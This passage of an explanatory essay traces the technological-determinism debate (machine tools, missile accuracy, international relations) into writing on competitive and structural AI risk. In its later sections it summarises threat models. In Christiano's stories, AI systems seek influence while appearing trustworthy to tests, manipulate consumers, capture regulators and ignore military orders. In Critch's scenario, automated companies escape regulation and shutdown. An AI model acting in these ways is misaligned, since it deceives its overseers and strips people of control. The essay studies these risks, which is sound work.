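Numerical control also had a rich customer in the Air Force, which wanted complicated aircraft parts and cared little about their cost. From 1949 it paid for research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to notes on *Social Choice in Machine Design*, an earlier essay by Noble, the military spent $62 million on development alone, and the resulting machines performed poorly and were too expensive for small firms. The Air Force also bought machines for its contractors. Nobody spent comparable sums on record-playback, so numerical control never had to beat it in an open market.

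Numerical control had a technical advantage for some work, such as certain aircraft parts whose shapes a machinist could not cut by hand and so could not record. Noble's case is stronger for the ordinary parts that made up most of the trade.

In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, B. Kuttner, who ran a machine-tool company in Michigan, and the journalist James Fallows both thought Noble had exaggerated the harm to workers. Kuttner said that aerospace firms had separated programming from cutting but owned fewer than 10% of the numerically controlled machines in use. Most were in small job shops, where he thought the effect was "the opposite of deskilling". Fallows admired Noble's history but not his implication that automation almost inevitably oppresses workers.

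If Kuttner was right, the machine did not determine who would program it. A comparison of British and West German firms by Arndt Sorge and colleagues, published in 1983, supports him. German firms using computer-controlled tools more often let machinists write or correct the programs, while British firms tended to give the job to separate planning staff. The finding counts against Noble's gloomier conclusions but supports his basic claim that managers had a choice.

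### Why missiles became accurate

The first American intercontinental missiles, around 1960, were expected to miss their targets by a mile or more. The MX missile, which entered service in 1986, was expected to miss by about 100 metres. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), Donald MacKenzie argued that this improvement was neither inevitable nor a natural tendency of technology.

Missing by a mile hardly matters when the target is a city, but it matters a great deal when the target is a missile in a concrete silo. A common measure of the threat to a silo is Y^(2/3)/C², where Y is the power of the warhead and C the typical miss distance. Halving the miss distance increases the threat as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful. Accuracy was worth pursuing mainly for people who wanted to destroy the other side's weapons, and American officials disagreed about whether to try.

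MacKenzie traced the improvement to an alliance between Air Force officers who did want this and Charles Stark Draper's laboratory at MIT, which specialised in very precise gyroscopes. Both expected accuracy to keep improving. The officers planned missiles around the expected figures and paid for the research, and when engineers reached those figures, the expectation looked justified. MacKenzie described the trend as a self-fulfilling prophecy, since the officers would have stopped paying for further progress if they had stopped believing in it.

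His best evidence is that the same technology developed differently elsewhere. Aircraft also used gyroscopes to navigate, but once the error fell to about a nautical mile per hour of flight, most buyers wanted cheaper and more reliable instruments rather than more accurate ones. The American navy designed its first Polaris missiles to retaliate against cities, which required much less precision. France and China built nuclear missiles without pursuing extreme accuracy.

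Belief could not have made missiles accurate without good gyroscopes, and rivalry also mattered. The Navy eventually built the Trident D5, which could threaten missile silos, partly under pressure to match the Air Force's capabilities. But the Navy and the Air Force answered to the same president and Congress, who could have told either to stop.

### Friends, enemies and missiles

British missiles could destroy American cities, but the United States has never worried about them as it did about Soviet missiles. Wendt (1992), in *Anarchy is what States Make of it*, used this contrast to argue that states become rivals through identities they acquire in dealing with one another, not simply because there is no world government. If one state treats another's precautions as a threat and responds in kind, both may come to see each other as enemies.

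Wendt was replying to Waltz and his followers, who held that any state that fails to look after itself will be driven from the system. Wendt argued that looking after oneself is an institution that states have learned and can sometimes unlearn. He pointed to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader who tried in the late 1980s to convince the West that his country was no longer an enemy.

Fiammenghi (2018), in *Anarchy is what states make of it*, objects that Waltz never assumed that all states are aggressive. Waltz claimed only that competition will continue unless all or almost all states become permanently peaceful. A peaceful state with one dangerous neighbour may have to join an alliance it dislikes, whatever its own identity. If a region has 20 states and each independently has a 95% chance of remaining peaceful, the probability that all 20 will is only 36%. Shared norms would improve the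 odds, but Fiammenghi finds no evidence that all the states in a system have ever held the same norms.

Wendt accepted that a single predatory state may force others to defend themselves. His argument works better for a pair such as the United States and Canada than for a world where some governments want their neighbours' land.

### Whether beliefs can be selected

Even if beliefs explain what people build, competition might still decide which beliefs last. A cycling club whose members refuse ugly tyres will win fewer races, and a manufacturer who insists on an expensive craft method may lose customers. If so, a historian who shows that a choice depended on somebody's values has explained only the first step, because people with other values may have made other choices and disappeared.

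This reply holds only where a contest actually takes place. No two countries have fought a nuclear war, so none has lost one because its missiles were inaccurate, and the belief in accuracy survived untested. In the 1950s, Air Force funding meant that numerical control did not have to survive in the market. Fazal found that states have seldom died since 1945. A government can therefore hold harmful beliefs about its neighbours for a long time.

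### Dafoe's mechanism

Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, tried to reconcile the two sides in *On Technological Determinism* (2015). He complained that scholars mostly used the phrase "technological determinism" to dismiss one another. He treated it as a family of claims that differ in how far technology develops by its own logic and how strongly it shapes society. Heilbroner had claimed that it does both. The historian Thomas Hughes took a middle position, arguing that people can steer a young technology such as electric power but find it much harder to change once cities and companies have been built around it.

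Dafoe thought constructivists and determinists could each be right under particular conditions, especially at different scales. A historian who studies ten years at one factory will see managers arguing over decisions that could have gone either way, while someone who compares continents over a thousand years will see that farming, writing and firearms spread almost everywhere.

Dafoe explained the large-scale pattern with "military–economic adaptationism". People adopt new tools and institutions for many reasons, including vanity and religious belief, but the tools and institutions that bring wealth or military strength tend to spread because societies that have them conquer or outgrow other societies, or inspire them to copy. Local actors can refuse, perhaps for generations, but this has little effect on the overall result if other societies accept. Dafoe presented this as a special case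 of a broader theory in which other pressures can also determine what spreads. The broader theory leaves room for mild forms of constructivism.

The table shows why scale matters, using the example of two equally powerful neighbours, one of which adopts a practice that makes its power grow slightly faster. The calculation uses the earlier formula for the outcome of a war, with a = 2.

| Extra growth from the practice | After 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
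|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 1.2 times as powerful, 60% chance of winning | 2.7 times, 88% | 7.2 times, 98% |
| 0.2% a year | 1.02 times, 51% | 1.1 times, 55% | 1.2 times, 60% |

In the first row, a society that refuses the practice can survive for a decade but not for a century. In the second, it is still fairly safe after a century. The claim that "competition decides in the long run" is of little use without estimates of how large the advantage is and how often the societies fight.

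Japan fits the theory reasonably well. Its armies used firearms on a large scale in the late sixteenth century. After the Tokugawa shoguns ended the civil wars, they restricted gun-making, and military technology stagnated for over two hundred years. The sea protected Japan, and the government faced few serious challengers at home. In 1853 Americans arrived in steam warships and demanded access to Japanese ports. Within 25 years a new government had introduced conscription and abolished the privileges of the samurai. Competition did eventually constrain Japan, but only after ten generations.

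### How to tell Noble from Dafoe

Noble would expect techniques to follow the balance of power between managers and workers, even where firms compete hard. Dafoe would expect the resulting differences in technique to shrink the longer and harder firms compete. A good test would follow similar firms under different labour arrangements and see whether those under one arrangement steadily took business from the rest.

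Some of the later history supports Dafoe's argument. In the late 1970s and 1980s, Japanese manufacturers took much of the American market for machine tools with cheaper, simpler computer-controlled models that suited small firms. Once buyers had this alternative, the expensive approach that the Air Force had supported could not survive everywhere. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing*, by the economists Leah Boustan, Jiwon Choi and David Clingingsmith, found that industries more exposed to computerized tools between 1970 and 2010 raised their labour productivity and employed fewer production workers. A company that kept to hand-operated machines would probably have struggled.

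But that study compares computerized tools with the older machines, not with the improved record-playback system that nobody paid to develop. It also found that union members were protected from the job losses, so bargaining affected who lost work. And German firms gave machinists more responsibility and stayed in world markets. This evidence suggests that competition made some kind of automation hard to refuse but left considerable freedom over who would control it.

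Dafoe's view cannot be tested if every surviving difference counts as the "short run". A believer in his mechanism should say in advance how quickly firms or states that abstain will fall behind. A follower of Noble should likewise show that the abandoned technique could have worked at a competitive price.

### From determinism to AI governance

In 2018 Dafoe published *AI Governance: A Research Agenda* at the University of Oxford, where he led a new centre on the subject. One of the extreme risks it describes is the erosion of values through competition, in which people repeatedly have to choose between what they care about and what will keep them competitive. The agenda applies the mechanism from his 2015 article to a future technology. The following year he and Remco Zwetsloot wrote about structural risk, which is harm from AI that arises from the incentives between actors.

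Dafoe joined the AI company DeepMind in 2021 and continued to work on the underlying theory, as in *Anarchy as Architect*. The link between the older debate about technology and current writing on AI risk is unusually easy to document because he contributed to both. AI researchers did not necessarily learn to worry about races from him, since Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had circulated their model of an AI race in 2013, two years before his article appeared.

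### Talking a race into existence

MacKenzie's self-fulfilling prophecy applies to AI. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* warned that if everyone thinks technological trends are inescapable, they probably will be, because people who ought to help decide how to use a technology will not bother. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet, because it encourages governments to treat foreign researchers as opponents and makes caution look like surrender. If a real race follows, developers may neglect safety, and a victory could leave dangerous power in very few hands.

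Whether talk can do this depends on which game the rivals are playing. Alarming speeches would change nothing in the lenders' prisoner's dilemma, but in their assurance game they could lower one lender's trust in the other from 60% to 40%. That is below the threshold of one half, so the lender would drop human review, and the other, seeing this, would have good reason to do the same.

A mistaken belief about a rival helped produce the atomic bomb. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In late 1944 American investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the Germans were nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat left the project over this, but almost all his colleagues stayed. Correcting a mistaken belief about a rival may come too late to stop a project once the organisation has other reasons to continue.

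Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese national effort to reach superintelligence before the United States, though American companies and officials often spoke as if there were one. Chinese policy partly supports him. The "AI Plus" plan, issued in August 2025, is mostly about getting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. Chinese companies are more ambitious, and Alibaba's chief executive said the same year that artificial general intelligence was his firm's main goal. A government can also hide a military programme, so the absence of a public one is limited reassurance.

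It is harder to show that the rhetoric has caused the racing. Governments talk about a race when they fear one, and a rival's achievements may alarm them more than its statements. After DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a champion Go player in 2016, two professors who had advised the Chinese government compared the event to the shock of the Soviet Sputnik satellite in the United States.

Predictions of inevitability can also provoke resistance. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) examines why some warnings lead to constructive action while others are ignored. One example is an October 2025 video in which the American senator Bernie Sanders warned that AI could wipe out the working class. Sanders wanted his audience to change the outcome, whereas a company that tells Congress it must build faster because China will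 do so is asking for permission to continue.

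## Evolutionary futures: Bostrom, Hanson and Alexander, 2002 to 2016

Thirteen years before Dafoe's article on technological determinism, the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar argument to the whole future of intelligent life. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) listed ways humanity could die out or permanently lose most of its potential. He called the sudden ones "bangs" and the slowest ones "whimpers". In one whimper, evolution wears away whatever people value, without any war or accident. Bostrom cited Bill Joy's *Wired* essay and thanked Joy for discussions, but for this scenario he relied more on the American economist Robin Hanson.

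Bostrom gave the full argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), a paper he had begun circulating in 2001. He wanted to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution will keep producing better forms of life because it has produced us. Even if life had died out on nearly every planet where it began, the survivors would still look back on a history of steady progress.

### Minds without enjoyment

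Bostrom's scenarios start with uploading, a hypothetical technology that would scan a human brain and run it as a computer program. An uploaded mind, or upload, could copy itself almost instantly, whereas a child needs about fifteen years to mature. Evolution among uploads could therefore be very fast.

Uploads might find it cheaper to hire specialised programs than to do their own arithmetic, choose their own words or, eventually, run their own lives. Those that still did their own thinking would lose ground to more efficient competitors. The economy might end up consisting of programs so unlike a human mind that none of them was conscious, and it could be rich and inventive with "nobody there to benefit from it".

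Even if the workers stayed conscious, they might have no time for jokes, love or music, because only constant repetitive work would pay. Bostrom argues that people enjoy these things because enjoying them once helped our ancestors to reproduce, and nothing guarantees that it always will. Music and humour might survive as ways of showing off, like a peacock's tail. But uploads would not need to attract mates, and an auditor could inspect their abilities directly, just as professional lenders already prefer to see a borrower's bank statement rather than an expensive watch.

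Bostrom distinguishes between these "hobbyists" owning a shrinking share of wealth and their disappearing altogether. Suppose hobbyists and pure workers start with equal wealth. The workers reinvest everything and grow 5% richer each year, while the hobbyists spend a fifth of their returns on things they enjoy and grow 4% richer. After a century the hobbyists are 50 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from a half to 28%. After five centuries it is below 1%. Bostrom thinks even this would be a disaster, because the workers would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives. Someone who cares mainly about how well the hobbyists live could reasonably disagree. For the hobbyists to disappear altogether, the workers would probably have to take their property, by force or by influencing governments.

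### Why Bostrom wanted a singleton

Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the hobbyists could preserve their way of life by spending their own money on it. More productive competitors could rob them, and their descendants might stop caring about hobbies. They might also free ride. If a million people all want conscious, happy beings to exist in the distant future, each might leave the expense to the others.

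A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise the hobbyists. But its country would then grow more slowly than countries that didn't, so selection would operate through competition between countries. A country that foresaw this might abandon the subsidy before losing anything. Bostrom's argument therefore contains selection, anticipation and free riding.

Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton" could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the top and so no external competitors. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, a stable alliance or even a shared moral code with its own enforcement. This definition is so broad that any agreement that reliably stopped the race might count as a singleton, which makes his conclusion nearly true by definition. How much power such an agreement would need is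 still an open question. The Montreal Protocol, for example, controlled one group of chemicals without governing anything else.

The remedy also has dangers, and *Existential Risks* had already listed a repressive global regime and a misguided world government among its disasters. Weber had worried that people would lose a protection if public and private power merged, and a bad singleton would leave them no rival power to turn to. Bostrom concedes that such a regime might be permanent. He also says that nobody knows whether evolution is heading towards his scenarios.

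### Hanson's copied workers

Bostrom took the economics of uploads from Hanson's 1994 essay *If Uploads Come First*. Hanson, who teaches at George Mason University, later expanded the essay into a book, *The Age of Em* (2016), in which he calls uploads "ems", short for emulations.

Suppose running a copy of a good lawyer costs $1 an hour in hardware and electricity, and clients pay $100 an hour for her work. Anyone who makes another copy gains $99 an hour, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the fee down to little more than $1. Even if 999 lawyers in a thousand find that wage insulting and refuse to work for less than $50, copies of the thousandth can supply the whole market at the lower fee. Hanson expects most ems to be copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people.

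Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population growth would keep most people poor. Bostrom thinks rich countries have escaped this partly because people reproduce slowly and often want few children. Neither factor would limit the number of uploads. A population that doubled every week would grow from one upload to a billion in 30 weeks. Even if the economy doubled every month, it would grow only about 120-fold in that time. A government that guaranteed every upload an income without limiting copying would soon go bankrupt.

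Hanson accepts most of this but finds the result much less frightening. An em on a subsistence wage need not be hungry, ill or in pain, and it can live in a beautiful virtual house because virtual houses cost almost nothing. Most people in history lived close to subsistence, and Hanson thinks many of them had lives worth living. If ems do too, a world with vast numbers of them contains a great deal of good. He also expects engineers to learn to copy brains long before they understand them well enough to redesign them. Ems would still fall in love and tell jokes, because nobody would know how to remove those traits without damaging an em's ability to work.

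Much of the disagreement depends on how long that last condition holds. Bostrom's unconscious economy requires minds that engineers can take apart, which they can't do with Hanson's ems. But Hanson thinks the age of ems might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaces it, so he gives little reassurance about what follows. In a 1998 paper on space colonisation, he had described a race that favours colonists who spend everything they have on reaching the next star.

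### What happens to people who own things

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Superintelligence* (2014), which includes a chapter on multipolar scenarios, futures in which several AI-enabled powers or firms compete and none dominates. He imagines machine workers that are cheaper and more skilled than people in almost every job. Some customers might still pay extra for things made by people, as they do now for traditional handicrafts.

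Bostrom compares human workers to horses. The United States had about 26 million horses in 1915 and about 2 million by the early 1950s, after cars and tractors had made most of them uneconomic to keep. Unlike horses, people own land, shares and houses, and an economy that grew enormously could make even small owners rich after their wages had disappeared. This protects only people who own something and whose property rights survive, and Bostrom had given reasons in 2004 to doubt that such rights would last.

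### Alexander's Moloch

The argument reached a much wider audience through *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), an essay that the American psychiatrist Scott Alexander published on his blog *Slate Star Codex*. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for whatever has made modern civilisation so cruel. Alexander uses the name for competition that nobody controls. The AI researcher Andrew Critch later acknowledged the essay in his own work.

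His central step is that when competitors can gain an advantage by sacrificing something they value, those who sacrifice it displace those who don't. Once all the survivors have made the sacrifice, none of them has an advantage over the others, and the thing they valued is gone. In one of his examples, rats reach an island with plenty of food and spend their spare time making art. When the island fills up, a sect that gives up art to look for food loses fewer of its young. After some generations there are no artists left, and any sect that tries to revive art dies out.

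Alexander gives fourteen examples, including arms races, cancer and a lake polluted by fish farms. The lake example has the same structure as Hardin's pasture. He admits that four of the fourteen involve little displacement. Scientific journals, for instance, gain nothing by changing alone, so they may keep publishing unreliable results for decades without any of them closing.

He names four things that have limited the damage so far:

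- Resources are sometimes so plentiful that competitors can afford to waste them.
- Physical limits can make cruelty unprofitable, since even a ruthless slaveholder has to let slaves eat and sleep.
- Competitors often have to satisfy people in order to win. A coffee plantation needs customers who like its coffee and workers willing to pick it.
- Governments, customs and other forms of coordination can punish anyone who makes the sacrifice.

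Alexander fears that technology will weaken all four. A robot that picks coffee doesn't sleep, and a plantation that uses robots no longer has to offer anyone a tolerable job. His remedy is a superintelligent "Gardener" that shares human values and is powerful enough to suppress competition. This is Bostrom's singleton in its most ambitious form. Alexander considers monarchy as a less exotic way to escape competition, but warns that it could produce a ruler like Stalin. A monarch also has to compete for the loyalty of generals and officials, and his country still has foreign rivals.

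*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that Alexander assumes people are completely selfish, and suggests that the result would change if they were only 95% selfish. This is a good answer to free riding, because slightly generous people may vote for a law or help to punish cheats, but a weaker answer to selection, because a few ruthless competitors can displace many kind ones.

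Another reply, *Moloch*, asks whether success depends on excelling at one thing or being adequate at several. Suppose a coffee plantation can divide 10 units of effort between yield and safety. If its success depends on the higher of its two scores, it should put all 10 units into either yield or safety. If its success depends on the lower score, it should put 5 into each. In the second case, competition protects safety, as long as buyers can see whether the coffee is safe.

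The central step also assumes that the sacrifice brings an advantage, but the twelfth hour of work brought none in Robert Gardner's mills.

### Does a path lead back to Marx?

Alexander's sweatshop owner, who would like to pay his workers more but would lose his business to cheaper rivals, closely resembles Marx's factory owner. Alexander noticed the similarity and wrote that Marx seemed to understand the point very well. But he also admitted to "very little knowledge of Marx", so direct borrowing is unlikely.

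No known evidence connects Marx's use of the Moloch image with Ginsberg's or Alexander's either. Marx compared child labour to the worship of Moloch in an 1864 address that celebrated the ten-hours law, but the image was already in common use by then. *"Moloch's bargain"?*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, traces Ginsberg's image to Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927), in which a factory machine becomes a Moloch that swallows workers.

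The British philosopher Nick Land is a more promising link. In the 1990s he described capitalism as a process that was building machine intelligence and would eventually leave people behind. He drew on *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), by the French writers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, who had drawn heavily on Marx. Land later quoted Marx as a forerunner of his own views. *Meditations on Moloch* discusses Land at length, mostly to reject his advice that societies submit to nature and competition.

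There is therefore a documented chain from Marx to Alexander, but Alexander probably didn't get the central step through it. He explains that step with evolution and Malthus, and quotes Bostrom and Hanson on where it leads. Land passed on something closer to Marx's other idea, that capital has its own drive, which competition merely transmits to the owners. Land had also reversed Marx's politics, since he welcomed the process that Marx wanted workers to overthrow.

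Land's influence is clearer in Alexander's *Ascended Economy?* (2016), which credits him as an inspiration but warns that Alexander may have misread him. Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars and replaces its inventor with a design program, its workers with robots and its chief executive with an algorithm, each time because it is profitable. An automated investment fund then buys the company, its customers become other automated companies, and eventually the whole economy grows without serving anyone.

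Such an economy might still have customers, contrary to a common objection, because an automated mine could sell iron to an automated factory and buy digging machines in return. Ownership is a more serious obstacle. Investment funds belong to people who eventually want to spend the money, and who can sell their shares or sue if they never receive any. The economy could stop serving human purposes only if the law allowed funds with no human beneficiaries, or if the owners lost the power to enforce their rights.

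### Forty-five experiments on competition and morals

Nobody can test these futures directly, but researchers have tested whether competition makes people behave worse. In one experiment, fewer people gave up money to save a mouse's life when trading in a market than when deciding alone. Later studies with other designs gave conflicting results.

Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, tried to settle the question, which they trace to a disagreement between Adam Smith and Marx. They invited research teams to design online experiments, each with one version that included competition and one that did not. Each team decided how to create competition and what to count as moral behaviour, but had to pay participants real money and could not deceive them. Ninety-five teams submitted designs. The organisers chose 50 at random, and 45 of those teams delivered working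 software. In January 2022 the organisers randomly assigned 18,123 people to the experiments, about 400 to each.

Competition made behaviour slightly worse. When the organisers analysed all the designs in the same way, the pooled effect was −0.086 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.144 to −0.027. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 52% of the time. The half of the designs that other teams had rated more highly showed no clear effect.

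Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Huber and colleagues estimate that the true effect varies between designs with a standard deviation of 0.169, about twice the size of the average effect. If the true effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten. This variation suggests that the kind of competition matters a lot. More intense competition may not be worse. *Psychological constraint on unethical behavior in team-based competition* cites an experiment in which unethical behaviour was most likely at a medium level of competition, though nobody is sure why.

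These results count against the idea that competition quickly corrupts most people. They are much weaker evidence about selection, which doesn't require anyone to change. Suppose cheats own a tenth of an industry and would cheat with or without competition. An experiment would show that competition had no effect on them. But if cheating raises a firm's growth from 3% to 5% a year, the cheats will own 43% of the industry after a century and 84% after two. In that time, though, customers might learn to avoid them and governments might pass laws against them. A short experiment would miss those responses too.

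A closer test of Alexander's central step would run for many rounds and replace the lowest earners with new players who copied the highest earners. It would also let the players talk and agree on fines, as the students in Ostrom's experiments could.

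## Structural risk, Christiano and Critch, 2018 to 2023

In 2019, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse, such as a forger making fake videos, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), thought this put too much attention on the last person or machine in a chain of causes. They wanted policymakers to look for structural risk as well, where the incentives between people or states make harm likely even if everyone is competent and means well. Experiments on competition take a similar approach when they change the rules of a game and leave the players as they are.

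They suggest asking whether the danger would be much smaller if one person had behaved differently. If not, it may help more to ask what created the dangerous conditions than what triggered the disaster. Their historical example is the railways of 1914. Interlocking timetables forced a country to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which put pressure on governments that thought they were defending themselves. Nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as planned. Historians still dispute how much the timetables contributed to the war.

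AI could have a similar effect. If it helped a state find its rivals' missile submarines, the rivals might escalate early in a crisis for fear of losing their ability to retaliate, even if nobody used an AI weapon. Structure can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. The car had detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. According to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, the engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

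Individual behaviour mattered too. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone. A more careful driver might well have prevented this death, though Uber would have kept testing its cars under the same pressure.

Calling a harm structural can also change who gets the blame. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people readily blame Boeing for the accidents of its 737 MAX airliner, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company that had cut corners would prefer the second description. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) points out that reserving the term for risks with especially important structural causes would leave the category with vague boundaries. Since most disasters involve incentives to some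 degree, it is more useful to ask how much of the danger a change in incentives would remove.

### Competition and everything else people value

In *AI Governance* (2020), Dafoe returned to the erosion of values he had described in 2018, and treated a race in which developers give up safety for speed as one example of it. He suggested that global economic competition might already be eroding privacy and relative equality, and that in the long run it could favour countries, companies or AI systems that make bad values permanent. This part of his work drew on Bostrom's 2004 paper and Hanson's *The Age of Em*, both of which he cited.

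One reader objected that competition often makes products safer, because customers will pay more for a safe car or a safe cot. If customers won't pay for safety, a seller who leaves it out may be giving them what they want. When Ford offered seat belts for an extra $27, only 2% of its buyers reportedly took them. The reader thought the real problem with unsafe AI was that it endangers people who neither make nor buy it.

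Dafoe replied that by "safety" he meant the part of safety that doesn't help a competitor win. He added that a race can be wasteful even if it endangers nobody outside it. He defined competitive pressure as how much a little more effort raises a competitor's chance of winning if the rival's effort stays the same.

Suppose two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each spends money on winning that it could have spent on something else it values, such as testing. If they spend x and y, the first wins with probability xᵃ/(xᵃ + yᵃ), the same formula as for the wars between simulated states. The table shows what they spend when neither can gain by changing only its own spending.

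| How much effort matters (a) | Each company spends | Chance of winning | Average gain after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (a lottery) | 0 | 50% | 50 |
| 1 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 2 | 50 | 50% | 0 |

Each company wins half the time in every row, so the extra spending gains them nothing. The pressure also depends on how close the race is. If a is 2 and both companies have spent 25, one more unit raises a company's chance of winning by about 2 percentage points. If the company has spent 25 and its rival 100, the same unit adds less than half a point. A developer with a long lead, or one far behind, therefore has less reason to cut its testing.

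### Christiano's two stories

Rivalry plays a much smaller part in *What failure looks like* (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. He wanted to replace the stereotype of a malicious machine that surprises its creators and quickly overpowers everyone, so he told two stories about a world in which many people and companies already use AI.

In Part I, society goes out "with a whimper" because AI is better at reaching goals that people can measure than goals they can't. It is easier to tell whether you have persuaded Bob to vote for Alice than whether you have helped him decide wisely. Machine learning adjusts a program until it scores well on some measure. It can try a huge number of ways to persuade Bob and keep the ones that work, but it has no comparable score for helping him decide wisely.

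Suppose a town has 100 crimes a year and judges its police by how many are reported. The police have 10 units of effort. Each unit spent on patrols prevents 3 crimes, while each unit spent on making complaints harder to file hides 5. Putting all 10 into patrols cuts reported crime to 70 and makes people safer. Even without competition from another police force, a program that searches more thoroughly for ways to lower the figure will find that obstructing complaints cuts it to 50, though all 100 crimes still happen.

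Christiano expects that people will at first notice such failures and improve their measures. As the world becomes more complicated, they will need automated systems to do that too, and those systems will also pursue measurable goals. Companies will increasingly profit by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors will own growing fortunes on paper, while their advisers give them the false impression that their money is having an effect. People really will get richer for some time, so informed observers may disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some states may "put on the brakes", but they will quickly fall behind their competitors economically and militarily.

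Part II, which ends "with a bang", concerns patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, as a corrupt bureaucracy does. Training tries out many ways for an AI system to behave and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence and understands its situation will also score well, because good performance leads people to deploy and trust it. Its score may match that of a system that is only doing its job. Tests for trustworthiness may make matters worse by rewarding whatever looks trustworthy.

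Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems. Many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, whereas the goal developers intend is a narrow target. But training changes a system gradually, so it might instil roughly the right behaviour before the system was sophisticated enough to benefit from pretending. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would appear by default.

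At first these systems would be useful and look harmless. The danger would come once people relied on automation so heavily that they could not recover if many systems failed together. During a war or a serious cyberattack, a few systems might stop behaving as intended. The disruption would push other systems outside the conditions they were trained for, causing more failures. The failure could also happen quietly, if military leaders gave an order and found that their automated forces did not carry it out.

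The selection in this story happens inside the training process, through the developer's own scoring, so a company with no rivals would face the same problem. Christiano even mentions competition among the things that might stop influence-seekers from dominating a system. For example, independently built AI systems might expose each other's misconduct, though they would help less if they had all learned the same habits. Rivalry could still make both stories more likely by hurrying developers, since Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast.

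### From one AI system to many

Andrew Critch, of the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger, then at the Montreal institute Mila, thought technical researchers had concentrated too much on how one person or institution can delegate safely to one AI system. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, published in 2020, they argued that this arrangement would not last. Outsiders would want a share in the control of any powerful system, and its creators might disagree about how to use it. The creators would also have reason to sell copies, and other laboratories would build their own versions. Many people would then be delegating to many systems, with combined effects that nobody had planned.

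Their example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when competing firms' trading programs interacted and American share prices plunged within minutes. People intervened and prices recovered. Critch and Krueger also cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism, and say they aim to prepare for such problems, not to predict that society will fail to solve them.

One of Critch and Krueger's scenarios begins with autonomous corporations in finance or manufacturing, which later spread to mining and forestry. People can bargain with these corporations as long as the corporations need something from them, but would lose that leverage if the corporations could supply one another with everything they needed. Critch and Krueger thought the corporations' pollution and use of resources would then endanger people by default, because humans can survive only in a narrow range of conditions. To prevent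 this, the leading corporations would have to coordinate to protect people for some reason other than profit.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) developed this scenario into a set of stories. A robust agent-agnostic process keeps going when someone disturbs it, and reaches much the same result whoever carries out each step. Critch's everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and she catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay behind.

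In Critch's main story, which he gives in four versions, some companies begin to automate their work with AI, and the others fall behind. Automated companies in materials, construction and utilities trade with each other until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from anyone else. People get cheap goods and generous retirement packages, but regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. By the time everyone agrees that the companies are harmful, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies gradually use up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that people need.

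| Version | What is different |
|---|---|
| Management first | AI replaces managers before engineers, and companies adopt digital currencies that leave regulators without a paper trail |
| Engineering first | AI replaces engineers before managers |
| Banks adapt | Banks automate to keep up, and countries that regulate strictly relax their rules or fall behind |
| Flash economy | Automated organisations make deals with companies online and begin covering the Earth with factories in the second year |

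Critch describes competitive pressure as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat keeps a room warm whichever window lets in the cold. Competition rewards faster production whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first, so stopping one company would make little difference. He recommends reducing the pressure, finding more cooperative ways to do business, and building AI systems that strongly prefer to keep people alive and in control. Control loops can also be useful, and he supports a proposal by Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield for a market in which private regulators compete to control AI risks.

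He applies the same idea to a "flash war". Two countries use AI to monitor each other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, a malfunctioning system retaliates automatically. In another, it misinforms human officers, who retaliate as instructed. The second version assumes that the officers obey, but in 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer warning of American missiles was a false alarm. A person in the loop can therefore matter a great deal, although threatening annihilation is dangerous however good the officers are.

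Critch assumes strong competitive pressure in every version of his story, so reaching the same ending each time doesn't show that the ending is robust in the real world. One commenter objected that large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may turn against automation. Syverson found wide differences in productivity between American factories, which supports the objection.

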